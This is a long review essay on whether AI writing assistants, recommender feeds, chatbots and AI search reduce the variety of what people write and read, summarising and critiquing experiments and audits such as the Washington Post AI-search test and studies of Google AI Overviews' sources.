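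It is also a theorem that individuals conform at least as much as is good for the group, but the proof relies on the convenient assumptions that benefits and costs grow with the square of the distance between styles and that no two writers share any quirks.

The argument extends a result about hiring proved in Kleinberg and Raghavan's *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*. Two employers choose from the same applicants, and a shared algorithm ranks the applicants more accurately than either employer's own recruiters. Each employer does better by using the algorithm, whatever the other does. But when both use it, their hires can be worse overall than if both had relied on their recruiters, because the second ranking no longer adds an independent judgement. Everyone chooses sensibly in both hiring and writing, but the loss in hiring comes from repeating the same errors, while the loss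 in writing comes from losing contrast that other people valued.

### Choices in designing a writing tool

The best evidence available to designers is about when the tool should step in. In Hosanagar and Ahn's *Designing human and generative AI collaboration* (2024), 285 students wrote a 1,000-word story alone and, on another day, a second one with ChatGPT 3.5. The average similarity between stories was 0.647 without AI, 0.710 when students planned the story and AI drafted it, 0.743 when they shared every stage, and 0.779 when AI did everything and students only approved the results. The researchers randomly assigned students to the three ways of using AI, so those comparisons are stronger than the one with unassisted writing, which everyone did first. Letting students plan took no longer overall than leaving everything to AI.

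*Dynamics of Collective Diversity in Human-AI Co-Creation for Creative Tasks* (Nguyen, Tschiatschek and colleagues, 2026) compared writing a first draft for AI to finish with finishing an AI draft. Both preserved more variety than copying AI output but less than writing alone. Writing the first draft gave better results but saved hardly any time, so a hurried user will probably choose the AI draft. Asking the user for a short plan may be a workable compromise. The eulogy tool, for example, could ask what the family most wants people to remember before it suggests anything.

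Offering several options helps little if everyone's options come from the same source. In Doshi and Hauser's experiment, access to five ideas made stories almost as similar as access to one. Wan and Kalman instead varied the prompts by inventing ten personas and having GPT-4o write 30 plots as each. They then gave writers plots at random from the whole set. Average similarity was 90.6 without AI, 90.1 with one plot and 90.2 with up to five. This is encouraging, but 97 stories may be too few to detect a small increase. The most distinctive persona was a comedy lover called Carlos from the Caribbean, so designers who copy the method should avoid relying on stereotypes for variety. Nguyen and colleagues also report that less variety is lost when models or personas are mixed and people work through ideas with the AI in smaller steps.

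AI feedback seems to reduce variety in people's writing less than AI rewriting does. Wan and Kalman cite an experiment by Chen and Chan on advertising copy, in which similarity rose by 60 per cent when AI wrote the text and by 32 per cent when it reviewed people's drafts. A tool that only asked questions might preserve more variety, but none of these experiments tested one.

None of them tested an instruction to preserve dialect either. Asking only for grammar corrections is not enough, since this usually reduced variation too in Sourati and colleagues' experiment. A tool could, for example, let users choose Indian English and then leave "prepone" (to move a meeting earlier) unchanged. The closest evidence comes from Dong and Yakura, who let non-native speakers work with the AI in their own language and translate at the end. The 84 who did so produced the most varied metaphors of the AI users,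 but they chose this method themselves and may have differed from the rest in other ways.

### Comparing assisted and unassisted groups

A company can check its own tool by giving it to a random half of, say, 200 volunteers and setting everyone the same task. The other half must work without assistance. To help ensure this, Dong and Yakura's software ended a session when someone switched browser tabs twice.

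For each text, the company measures how similar it is to the average of the other texts in its group, as Dong and Yakura did. It should do this separately for the main ideas and the full wording, and count the distinct ideas by hand, since similarity scores don't show how many there are. Readers who don't know which texts had help should rate the quality. To judge whether a difference is due to chance, the company should resample writers, not pairs of texts. It should also repeat the comparison within each dialect or country, and check whether texts from one have moved closer to unassisted writing from another.

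Comparing all users before and after a partial launch can mislead. Nguyen and colleagues give a formula for the variety in a population where a share x uses the tool:

D(x) = (1 − x)² · D_alone + x² · D_tool + 2x(1 − x) · D_between

D_alone is the average difference between two unassisted texts, D_tool is the average difference between two assisted texts, and D_between is the average difference between an assisted and an unassisted text. Suppose these are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.7, which are invented numbers. With no users, variety is 0.60. When a fifth of people use the tool, variety rises to 0.62 because the assisted texts are unlike everyone else's, so a small pilot would appear to increase variety. When everyone uses it, variety falls to 0.30.

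The same arithmetic may help explain a result that seems to contradict the others. In *The Dynamics of Collective Creativity in Human-AI Hybrid Societies* (2025), networks that mixed people and AI began with less varied stories than AI-only networks but ended with the most varied stories of all. People and AI may have contributed different kinds of story, and that advantage would disappear if everyone adopted the AI's kind.

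Finally, the company can take the tool away and give both halves another task. Nguyen and colleagues cite earlier work in which people's writing stayed more alike after the assistance ended.

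## Whether tailoring and AI search narrow what people see

A company can check whether its users' writing has grown more alike by comparing the texts. It is harder to tell whether a feed, a chatbot or a search page narrows what people see, because what a system offers, what people open and what they come to believe can change in different directions. For example, a man who looks up rent control might be offered ten articles and open two, and his opinion may or may not change.

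Results also depend on what researchers count. Ten links to ten different newspapers may all repeat one argument about rent control, while a single newspaper can print arguments for and against it. In many pairs of studies that seem to contradict each other, one counted topics and the other counted sources, claims or viewpoints.

### What recommender systems did to variety

In *The Filter Bubble* (2011), Eli Pariser warned that personalised search and feeds would show people only what already suited them. The first tests of this idea used films, music and shopping, where researchers could track what people chose.

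Nguyen, Hui and colleagues (2014), in *Exploring the Filter Bubble*, followed users of a film-rating site. The films that the site recommended to each user grew slightly more alike over time, but people who took the recommendations narrowed less than people who ignored them. In the same year, Hosanagar, Fleder and colleagues, in *Will the Global Village Fracture into Tribes?*, found that music recommendations widened people's interests and gave them more in common, both because people listened to more music and because they chose a more similar mix.

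*How Do Recommender Systems Affect Sales Diversity?* (Lee and Hosanagar, 2019) reports a randomised experiment at a large North American retailer, in which recommendations concentrated total sales on fewer products, even where individual shoppers bought a wider range. Fleder and Hosanagar had earlier used a model to suggest that this could happen. *The Engagement-Diversity Connection* (Holtz and colleagues, 2020) reports the reverse on Spotify, where personalised podcast recommendations made each listener's choices 11.5 per cent less diverse but the choices of all listeners together 6 per cent more diverse.

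| Study | What it compared | One person's range | The whole group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosanagar, Fleder and colleagues | Music listening with and without recommendations | Wider | People more alike |
| Lee and Hosanagar | Shopping with and without recommendations | Sometimes wider | Sales more concentrated |
| Holtz and colleagues | Personalised against popular podcasts | Narrower | More varied |

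The last two rows differ largely because the studies compared personalised recommendations with different alternatives. Spotify's control group saw the podcasts most popular with people of similar age and background, so they were already getting much the same list, and personalising it made listeners less alike in what they listened to. At the retailer, the alternative was no recommendations.

### Feeds, exposure and attitudes

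Experiments on social media can test whether changing what a system offers also changes what people think. Around the 2020 US election, Nyhan and colleagues cut content from politically like-minded sources by about a third in the Facebook feeds of 23,377 people. These users saw more from the other side, though they reacted to the remaining like-minded posts at a higher rate than before. *Opinion dynamics* (2025), a review of the field, notes that the predicted fall in polarised or extreme attitudes did not follow. Another team removed reshared posts from people's feeds and found no effect on polarised opinions either.

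Results from more recent experiments are more mixed. Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025) built a YouTube-like video site and gave nearly 9,000 people either balanced or slanted recommendations. The slant affected which videos people watched but had little effect on their policy views. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) did find an effect on political views in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*. In 2023 they assigned active US users of X to its algorithmic feed or a chronological one for seven weeks. People who switched to the algorithmic feed moved towards conservative positions on some issues, including the war in Ukraine. Switching the algorithm off did not reverse this, apparently because people kept following the conservative activists they had found through it.

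The hostility of posts may matter more than their range. Piccardi and colleagues (2025) moved posts expressing partisan animosity up or down in the X feeds of 1,256 people for ten days. This shifted feelings towards the other party by about two points on a 100-point scale. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (2026) tested five alternative ways of ranking posts on 9,386 people recruited between July and October 2024. One added posts that GPT-4o had classified as challenging political stereotypes, and another added news. The paper reports that this kind of ranking reduced polarisation without lowering engagement.

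Researchers can also change whom people follow without changing the algorithm. In *How social media creators shape mass politics* (2025), researchers encouraged young American adults to follow five video creators each during the 2024 campaign, and paid some of them up to $20 for each of nine quizzes on the creators' non-political content. These participants spent about 10 per cent more time on social media. The political mix of everything else they watched did not change significantly, so measuring only the slant of their wider feeds would not have detected the treatment.

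Showing people opposing views does not reliably make them less extreme or less hostile. *Opinion dynamics* describes an experiment by Bail and colleagues in which conservatives' positions could become more extreme after a bot showed them posts from the other side. *Radicalization Kinetics under Algorithmic Exposure in a Stochastic Multiplex Model* (2026) calls the field evidence mixed, since such exposure has also reduced hostility between parties. Its simulations produce either result, depending on whether people are drawn towards or repelled by the opinions they meet, but nobody has fitted the model to data.

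All these experiments change some people's feeds while leaving everyone else's alone, so they cannot show what would happen if a whole network saw different posts and people responded to each other. A null result after three months is also weak evidence about the effects of ten years of use.

### How people question a chatbot

In a feed, the system selects most of what people see, but chatbot users write their own questions, and their wording can narrow the answer before the model starts to respond.

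In *Generative Echo Chamber?*, Sharma, Liao and Xiao (2024) had 115 Americans research one of three disputes, such as whether to cancel student debt, and write a short essay. Some used a conventional search engine and others used a GPT-4 chatbot, with or without links to its sources. All three systems searched the same balanced collection of 47 documents on the topic. The researchers took the percentage of each person's queries that fitted their existing view and subtracted the percentage that went against it. The difference was 1.5 points for the search engine, 15.0 for the chatbot without links and 16.2 for the chatbot with links.

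People made about three and a half queries each, so 15 points is roughly half a query per person. The effect on opinions is less clear. Afterwards, everyone saw one article that supported their view and one that opposed it, and rated their agreement with each from 1 to 5. The gap between the two ratings was 0.8 points among search users and 1.8 to 1.9 among chatbot users. But the chatbot users' stated attitudes had not hardened, and their essays were no more one-sided. Sharma and colleagues call the wider gap polarisation, which is a strong word for a change that appeared in only some of their measures. In a second experiment with 213 people, a chatbot that shared the user's opinion made queries even more one-sided.

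Later work suggests that the problem extends beyond chatbots. *The narrow search effect and how broadening search promotes belief updating* (Leung and Urminsky, 2025) reports 21 studies with 9,906 people in total. When participants were asked what they would type into Google, between 9 and 34 per cent of their search terms leaned one way, depending on the topic, and the lean tended to match their beliefs. Few people did this on purpose. In a study about the health effects of foods that participants had chosen themselves, only 8 per cent said that they wanted to confirm what they already thought.

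Leung and Urminsky tested the effect of such searches by assigning search terms at random. People who searched for "nuclear energy is good" had much more favourable views afterwards than people who searched for "nuclear energy is bad", a difference of 1.39 standard deviations. For crime rates the difference was 0.29. They also showed 251 other people identical results under different search terms, and beliefs did not differ, so the results had caused the effect, not the wording of the query. ChatGPT's answers also made beliefs diverge, by about half a standard deviation on nuclear energy, crime and gas prices, although each answer acknowledged the opposing view.

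These figures exaggerate the effect in ordinary use, because everyone in the experiment had to use a one-sided query. When people wrote their own queries, the correlation between belief and wording was only 0.13 to 0.24 on the assigned topics. Prompting users to correct for their own narrow searches helped little, but people updated their beliefs more when the search engine or chatbot returned broader results. Designers are therefore better placed than users to fix the problem. For example, if someone asks about the dangers of caffeine, the system can answer the question and add what is known about the benefits.

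Some users may welcome answers that present multiple viewpoints. PsyPost's *News chatbots that present multiple viewpoints tend to earn the trust* reports on a study of whether a neutral news chatbot could reduce selective exposure, and describes greater trust among people who believe in conspiracies. However, trust in a chatbot is not evidence that its users go on to read more widely.

### A tailored bot among other people

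Most chatbot experiments pair one person with one chatbot. *Personalized Large Language Models Can Increase the Belief Accuracy of Social Networks* (Proma, Pate and colleagues, 2025) studied 1,265 people in small online groups around the 2024 US election. Each participant rated how much they believed a political statement that was objectively true or false, saw three responses, and could then change their rating. All three responses came from other participants in the control group, but in the treatment group one came from a bot that was given the correct answer and adapted its argument to the participant's likely news sources and style of reasoning.

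Beliefs moved towards the truth by 0.35 points on a five-point scale with the bot and by 0.10 without it. (One table in the paper swaps the two figures, but the text and charts both show the larger shift with the bot.) Participants then chose three accounts to follow, and 70 per cent of those who could follow the bot did so at least once. The experiment did not test an untailored bot, so it cannot show that tailoring worked better than giving everyone the same accurate paragraph would have.

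Proma and colleagues also report that people who met the bot went on to follow more accurate human participants. On a scale from 0 (fully accurate) to 4 (fully wrong), the accounts they followed averaged 1.55, compared with 2.02 in the control group. The comparison is flawed because, before averaging, the researchers removed the most accurate account each person followed, which was the bot for anyone who followed it. This would produce a gap even if the bot had no influence on which humans people followed. Suppose three human participants score 0, 2 and 4. A control participant who follows all three loses the 0, and the remaining two average 3. A treatment participant who follows the bot and two of the three at random loses only the bot, and the remaining two score 2 on average.

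If the effect on beliefs is real, this convergence was useful because people came to agree more about matters of fact. The same design could also spread falsehoods, as the researchers warn, because it worked by persuasion and the bot's accuracy came from its instructions.

### The Washington Post experiment

The largest test of AI search on real readers ran on *The Washington Post*'s website from 1 October to 7 November 2024. The newspaper randomly gave some visitors an AI answer above the ordinary search results. *Breaking News Out of the Filter Bubble* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) analyses the records of 37,561 readers in the test. The 26,639 in the control group saw a ranked list of articles, and the other 10,922 saw the same kind of list below an AI answer that cited up to five articles. Both groups searched the same archive.

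A topic model, software that sorts texts by subject, divided the archive's 370,654 articles among 58 topics, and an article could belong partly to several. For each reader, Lee and colleagues added up the topics of every article the reader opened after the first search. They did the same for every AI answer on the reader's screen, using the average topics of the articles the answer cited. They defined "shared information" as the 14 topics that reached the most readers in the control group.

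| Measure | Ordinary search | AI search, articles and answers | AI search, articles only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared information per reader | 0.676 | 1.144 | 0.685 |
| Readers reached by a shared topic | 36.9% | 55.4% | 35.1% |
| Effective number of topics per reader | 4.58 | 5.55 | 4.61 |
| Effective number of topics, whole group | 44.4 | 46.4 | 45.3 |
| Group's attention on the ten most popular topics | 41.1% | 36.7% | 38.2% |

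Shared information rose by 69 per cent, and each reader's attention also spread over more topics. Both were possible because readers received more of everything. Information on less widely read topics rose by 95 per cent, so shared topics fell from about 50 to 46 per cent of the total. The *Post*'s readers also covered a slightly wider range of topics as a group, unlike the four hypothetical readers who all got the same three topics.

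Readers with AI answers also searched 29 per cent more often than readers without them. After a search, they opened an article from the ordinary results 32 per cent of the time, compared with 53 per cent for the other group, but they opened an article cited in the AI answer 14 per cent of the time. They searched again 22 per cent of the time, compared with 10 per cent. About 21 per cent of searches ended the visit in both groups. Readers with AI answers read 18 per cent fewer articles per search but, because they searched more, 6 per cent more articles per person.

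The last column of the table gives the main reason for caution. When only opened articles are counted, a reader's effective number of topics was 4.58 with ordinary search and 4.61 with AI search, which is no detectable change. Slightly fewer readers opened an article on a shared topic. Readers did shift towards less popular topics, and the group's reading became a little less concentrated. But almost all of the growth in shared information and individual range comes from answers that the site displayed, and nobody knows how many people read those answers.

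Each answer also counts for as much as a whole article. Answers supplied 42 per cent of the "information" in the AI group but only 6 per cent of the words. An answer can raise the topic count more than an article can, because it blends several articles. If a reader opens two articles on two topics, her effective number of topics is 2. If the site then shows her an answer whose five sources cover five other topics, that number jumps to about 5.1, even if she scrolls past the answer. Real answers usually cite related articles, so the jump is normally smaller.

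Lee and colleagues tested how much such choices affect the result. Counting an answer as half an article reduced the increase in topics per reader from 0.97 to 0.61. The increase was 0.32 with a second topic model, and 4.22 when they judged answers by their text instead of their sources. AI search displayed a wider range of topics in every test, so that finding is solid, but the size of the increase depends on the method.

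The random assignment is open to some doubt because the *Post* did not disclose its assignment code, the proportion of readers who got AI answers varied from day to day, and the groups differed slightly before their first search. Adjusting for these differences barely changed the results. The figures for individual readers include only people with at least two articles or answers. This was 61 per cent of the AI group but 30 per cent of the control group, because displayed answers counted towards the minimum.

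More important for pluralism, the experiment measured the range of topics, not viewpoints. If a reader saw answers on immigration, housing and the Supreme Court that all took the same side, the experiment would still record a wide range. All the material came from one publisher's archive. The answers also responded to the query without using a profile of the reader, so the experiment has no bearing on the options that disappeared when MemBubble and PRISK gave models a user's memories or traits.

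### What AI Overviews offer instead of a list

Search companies choose among many publishers on the open web, and AI answers can change which ones people see. The most common example is Google's AI Overview, a summary above the search results that Google says more than 2 billion people see.

How often Google shows an AI Overview depends on the query. Grossman, Liu and colleagues, in *How Generative AI Disrupts Search*, sent Google 11,500 queries in December 2025 and got an Overview for 51.5 per cent of the ones that best represented real users. Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026), in *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, tried 55,393 trending searches in March and April 2026 and got one for 13.7 per cent of all searches and 64.7 per cent of those phrased as questions. Political searches in that trending sample produced Overviews less often than average, but Grossman and colleagues got them for 93.8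 per cent of queries about what individual politicians were known for. In Australia, the ADM+S Centre's *Google AI search summaries vary across political and news searches, study finds* (2026) reports Overviews on nearly half of 17,000 political and news results from mid-2025.

Audits also seem to disagree about whether Overviews use the same sources as ordinary search. The table shows why.

| What the audit compared | Overlap | Source |
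|---|---|---|
| Individual web pages, for each query | 18% | Grossman and colleagues |
| Websites cited in Overviews that also appear on the first page of results | 70% | Xu and colleagues |
| The 100 most-cited websites over all queries | 68% | Huang, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *Answer Bubbles* |

Two different Wikipedia articles count as different pages but the same website. The 18 per cent is also a stricter measure, Jaccard similarity, which divides the number of pages two lists share by the number of distinct pages across both. If two lists of nine links have three in common, the similarity is 3/15, or 20 per cent, even though the lists share a third of their links. The queries differed as well. An Overview therefore tends to draw on familiar websites but different pages.

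Google's own AI products differ from each other even more, with a page similarity of 11 per cent between Overviews and the Gemini chatbot. In Huang and colleagues' audit of 11,000 queries, a GPT model with web search shared about a quarter of its 100 most-cited websites with either Google system. It cited almost no social media, whereas social media made up 13 per cent of ordinary Google results. Someone who uses two of these tools will probably see different sources, though the answers may still agree.

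The AI tools cited a wider range of websites than ordinary search did, and their top links went to popular sites less often. Over the whole set of queries, Gemini cited about 25,700 distinct sites and Overviews about 20,700, compared with 19,000 for ordinary results. The top link went to one of the 1,000 most popular sites in 53 per cent of ordinary searches, 40 per cent of Overviews and 33 per cent of Gemini's answers. Some of this wider range exists because publishers have blocked Google's AI crawler. Gemini never cited 21 major publishers that block it, including the BBC, Reuters and *The New York Times*.

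It is unclear whether the replacements are worse. For questions about politicians, Grossman and colleagues found that 11.4 per cent of rated sources in Overviews had questionable credibility, compared with 10.6 per cent in ordinary results and 15.0 per cent in Gemini. Xu and colleagues, who used trending searches and a finer scale, found Overviews' sources more credible than the results below them. The two findings conflict less than their summaries suggest, because the gap between Overviews and ordinary results in the first study is small, at 0.8 percentage points.

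Chance also affects what people see. When Grossman and colleagues ran the same query twice from the same place and type of device, the Jaccard overlap between the two sets of pages was 66 per cent for Overviews and 78 per cent for ordinary search. Adding a question mark or changing "what is" to "what's" altered Overviews' sources further. These differences increase variety between users, but only at random.

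### What the summary does with its sources

A varied list of sources can still produce a one-sided answer. Grossman and colleagues asked 1,000 debate questions, such as whether governments should restrict meat consumption to limit global warming. They found that 33.4 per cent of the Overviews opened by answering yes or no, compared with 5.6 per cent of Gemini's answers. The Overviews may have covered both sides further down, but many people read only the opening. OpenAI and Anthropic set their own models to present several views on contested questions by default.

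Summaries also use some sources more than others. Huang and colleagues found that AI summaries over-represented Wikipedia and long documents, and under-used the social media posts they cited by up to 22 percentage points. This matters for the *Post* experiment, which assumed that an answer drew equally on each article it cited. A reader who sees a forum cited may assume that the answer reflects ordinary people's experience when it includes little of that experience.

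Tentative words such as "maybe" and "perhaps" made up 2.5 per cent of a GPT model's text without web search, 1.5 per cent with it, and 1.0 per cent of the text in Google's AI Overviews. Comparing the GPT model with and without search is fairer, because Google's Overviews use a different model and have shorter sentences. Hedging less may be right when a search has settled the facts, but on a question of values it can make one position sound like the only one.

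Cited sources do not always support the text. Xu and colleagues split Overviews into 98,020 claims and compared each with the cited pages. The pages contradicted or conflicted with 4.1 per cent of the claims and did not address another 7.0 per cent, though some of the latter may have rested on text the software could not retrieve.

### Concentration among news outlets

News follows a different pattern from the web as a whole. Nielsen, in *Generative AI news discovery looks much more concentrated*, used figures from the Institute for Public Policy Research, a British think tank, which had put 100 news questions to ChatGPT, Perplexity, Gemini and Google's AI Overviews. He calculated the Herfindahl–Hirschman Index, a standard measure of market concentration:

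HHI = Σ sᵢ²

Here sᵢ is outlet i's share of citations in per cent. Ten outlets with 10 per cent each give 1,000. One outlet with 40 per cent and six with 10 per cent each give 2,200, which is above the 2,000 that Nielsen uses as the threshold for a highly concentrated market. By this measure, all four AI tools were far more concentrated than any way of reaching online news in Britain in 2017, including search, social media and direct visits to newspaper sites.

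Nielsen warns that the figures are not directly comparable. The 2017 figures come mostly from tracking what people visited, while the AI figures come from what the tools cited in reply to invented questions. A hundred questions is also a small sample, and a different set might favour different outlets. Each tool preferred its own selection of brands, so people who use different tools may still see different news.

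The choice of index can reverse a ranking. *News Source Citing Patterns in AI Search Systems* (2025) used the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when every outlet gets the same number of citations and approaches 1 when one outlet gets them all.

| Company | Gini coefficient | Share of the top 20 outlets | Distinct outlets cited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 0.69 | 31.9% | 881 |
| Perplexity | 0.77 | 28.5% | 1,430 |

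Perplexity looks more concentrated by the Gini coefficient but less concentrated by the share of citations going to its top 20 outlets, because it cites hundreds of outlets only once or twice. Suppose a system cites ten newspapers ten times each, which gives a Gini coefficient of 0. If it then also cites ten local papers once each, the coefficient rises to 0.41, although readers have gained ten sources and lost none. OpenAI's models had both the highest coefficient, 0.83, and the fewest outlets, 707, so the two measures agree for them.

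A wide range of outlets is of little use if the articles do not answer the question. *Chatbot-guided Search delivers Low-Relevance News and can exacerbate Gender Gaps* audited 592,008 articles that systems retrieved for 80,640 political queries in 11 countries. It found that chatbot-guided search returns news of low relevance and can widen gender gaps. An audit of diversity should therefore have people check relevance too, because otherwise a developer could raise its diversity score by adding irrelevant articles.

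### Whether people look past the answer

A list of sources widens what people read only if they open some of them. Huang and colleagues cite a study by the Pew Research Center in which people clicked ordinary results about half as often when Google showed an AI summary, and clicked a source inside the summary in only 1 per cent of visits. Xu and colleagues cite a randomised experiment in which Overviews cut clicks on ordinary results by 38 per cent. At the *Post*, 14 per cent of searches led to a cited article, but those people had already chosen to visit a newspaper and many presumably wanted to read it, so this figure is a poor guide to behaviour on Google.

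People are less likely to visit other websites when they use a chatbot than when they use a search engine. Iannelli and Ai (2026), in *The New Shape of Search*, linked people's use of assistants to their browsing in the United States and Britain. For the average user, 34.1 per cent of assistant sessions involved no other website, compared with 19.5 per cent of the same users' search sessions. When people did visit other websites, they more often did so before using the assistant than after. Scrunch AI, the company behind the paper, does not disclose the size of its panel. People may also bring different tasks to an assistant than to a search engine, and some, such as polishing a letter, do not require a website.

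These figures mean that designers have to include the range of views in the text of the answer. If 99 in 100 people never open a citation, almost no one will read a dissenting source that appears only as a link.

### The range of claims in answers and web pages

None of these audits counts the claims in the answers. Wright, Masud and colleagues (2025), in *What and Whose Knowledge?*, did this for 27 models and 155 topics, from nuclear weapons to historical events in 12 countries. They asked about each topic in 200 ways, split the 1.7 million responses into 70 million claims, and used software to group claims with the same meaning. They then calculated the effective number of distinct claims per topic and compared it with the claims in the top 40 pages of a Google search.

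Web search produced an effective 3,110 claims per topic, compared with 2,621 for GPT-5, the most diverse of the models. Search was at least 18.7 per cent more diverse than GPT-5, and probably more, because the sample covered the web pages less completely than the models' answers. Letting models retrieve web pages added about 660 claims to an average of 940. Small models gave more varied claims than large ones, possibly because large models memorise more and so repeat the same material.

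In every model family except Qwen, newer versions tended to make more varied claims than older ones, with GPT-5 and Google's Gemma 3 showing the largest gains over the previous generation. The study includes no model released in 2026, so the gap with search may have narrowed or closed since.

These numbers measure what a system can offer a large population, since no single person reads 40 pages or asks the same question 200 ways. They are compatible with the *Post*'s result because a reader might come across more topics through AI search while the audience as a whole sees fewer claims about each one. The count also weights false claims the same as true ones, so part of the web's lead may be errors that a model shouldn't copy.

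Wright and colleagues also compared the claims in models' English answers with Wikipedia articles in English and in local languages to see whose knowledge they reflected. The answers reflected the English articles significantly more for five of eight countries, and didn't favour the local-language articles for any of them. Retrieval helped much more with some countries' topics than others, and helped most where the search results were themselves varied (r = 0.73). The researchers ran every search from the United States. A developer whose users ask about Brazilian history could instead run searches from Brazil in Portuguese, then count the claims again to see whether their range has grown.
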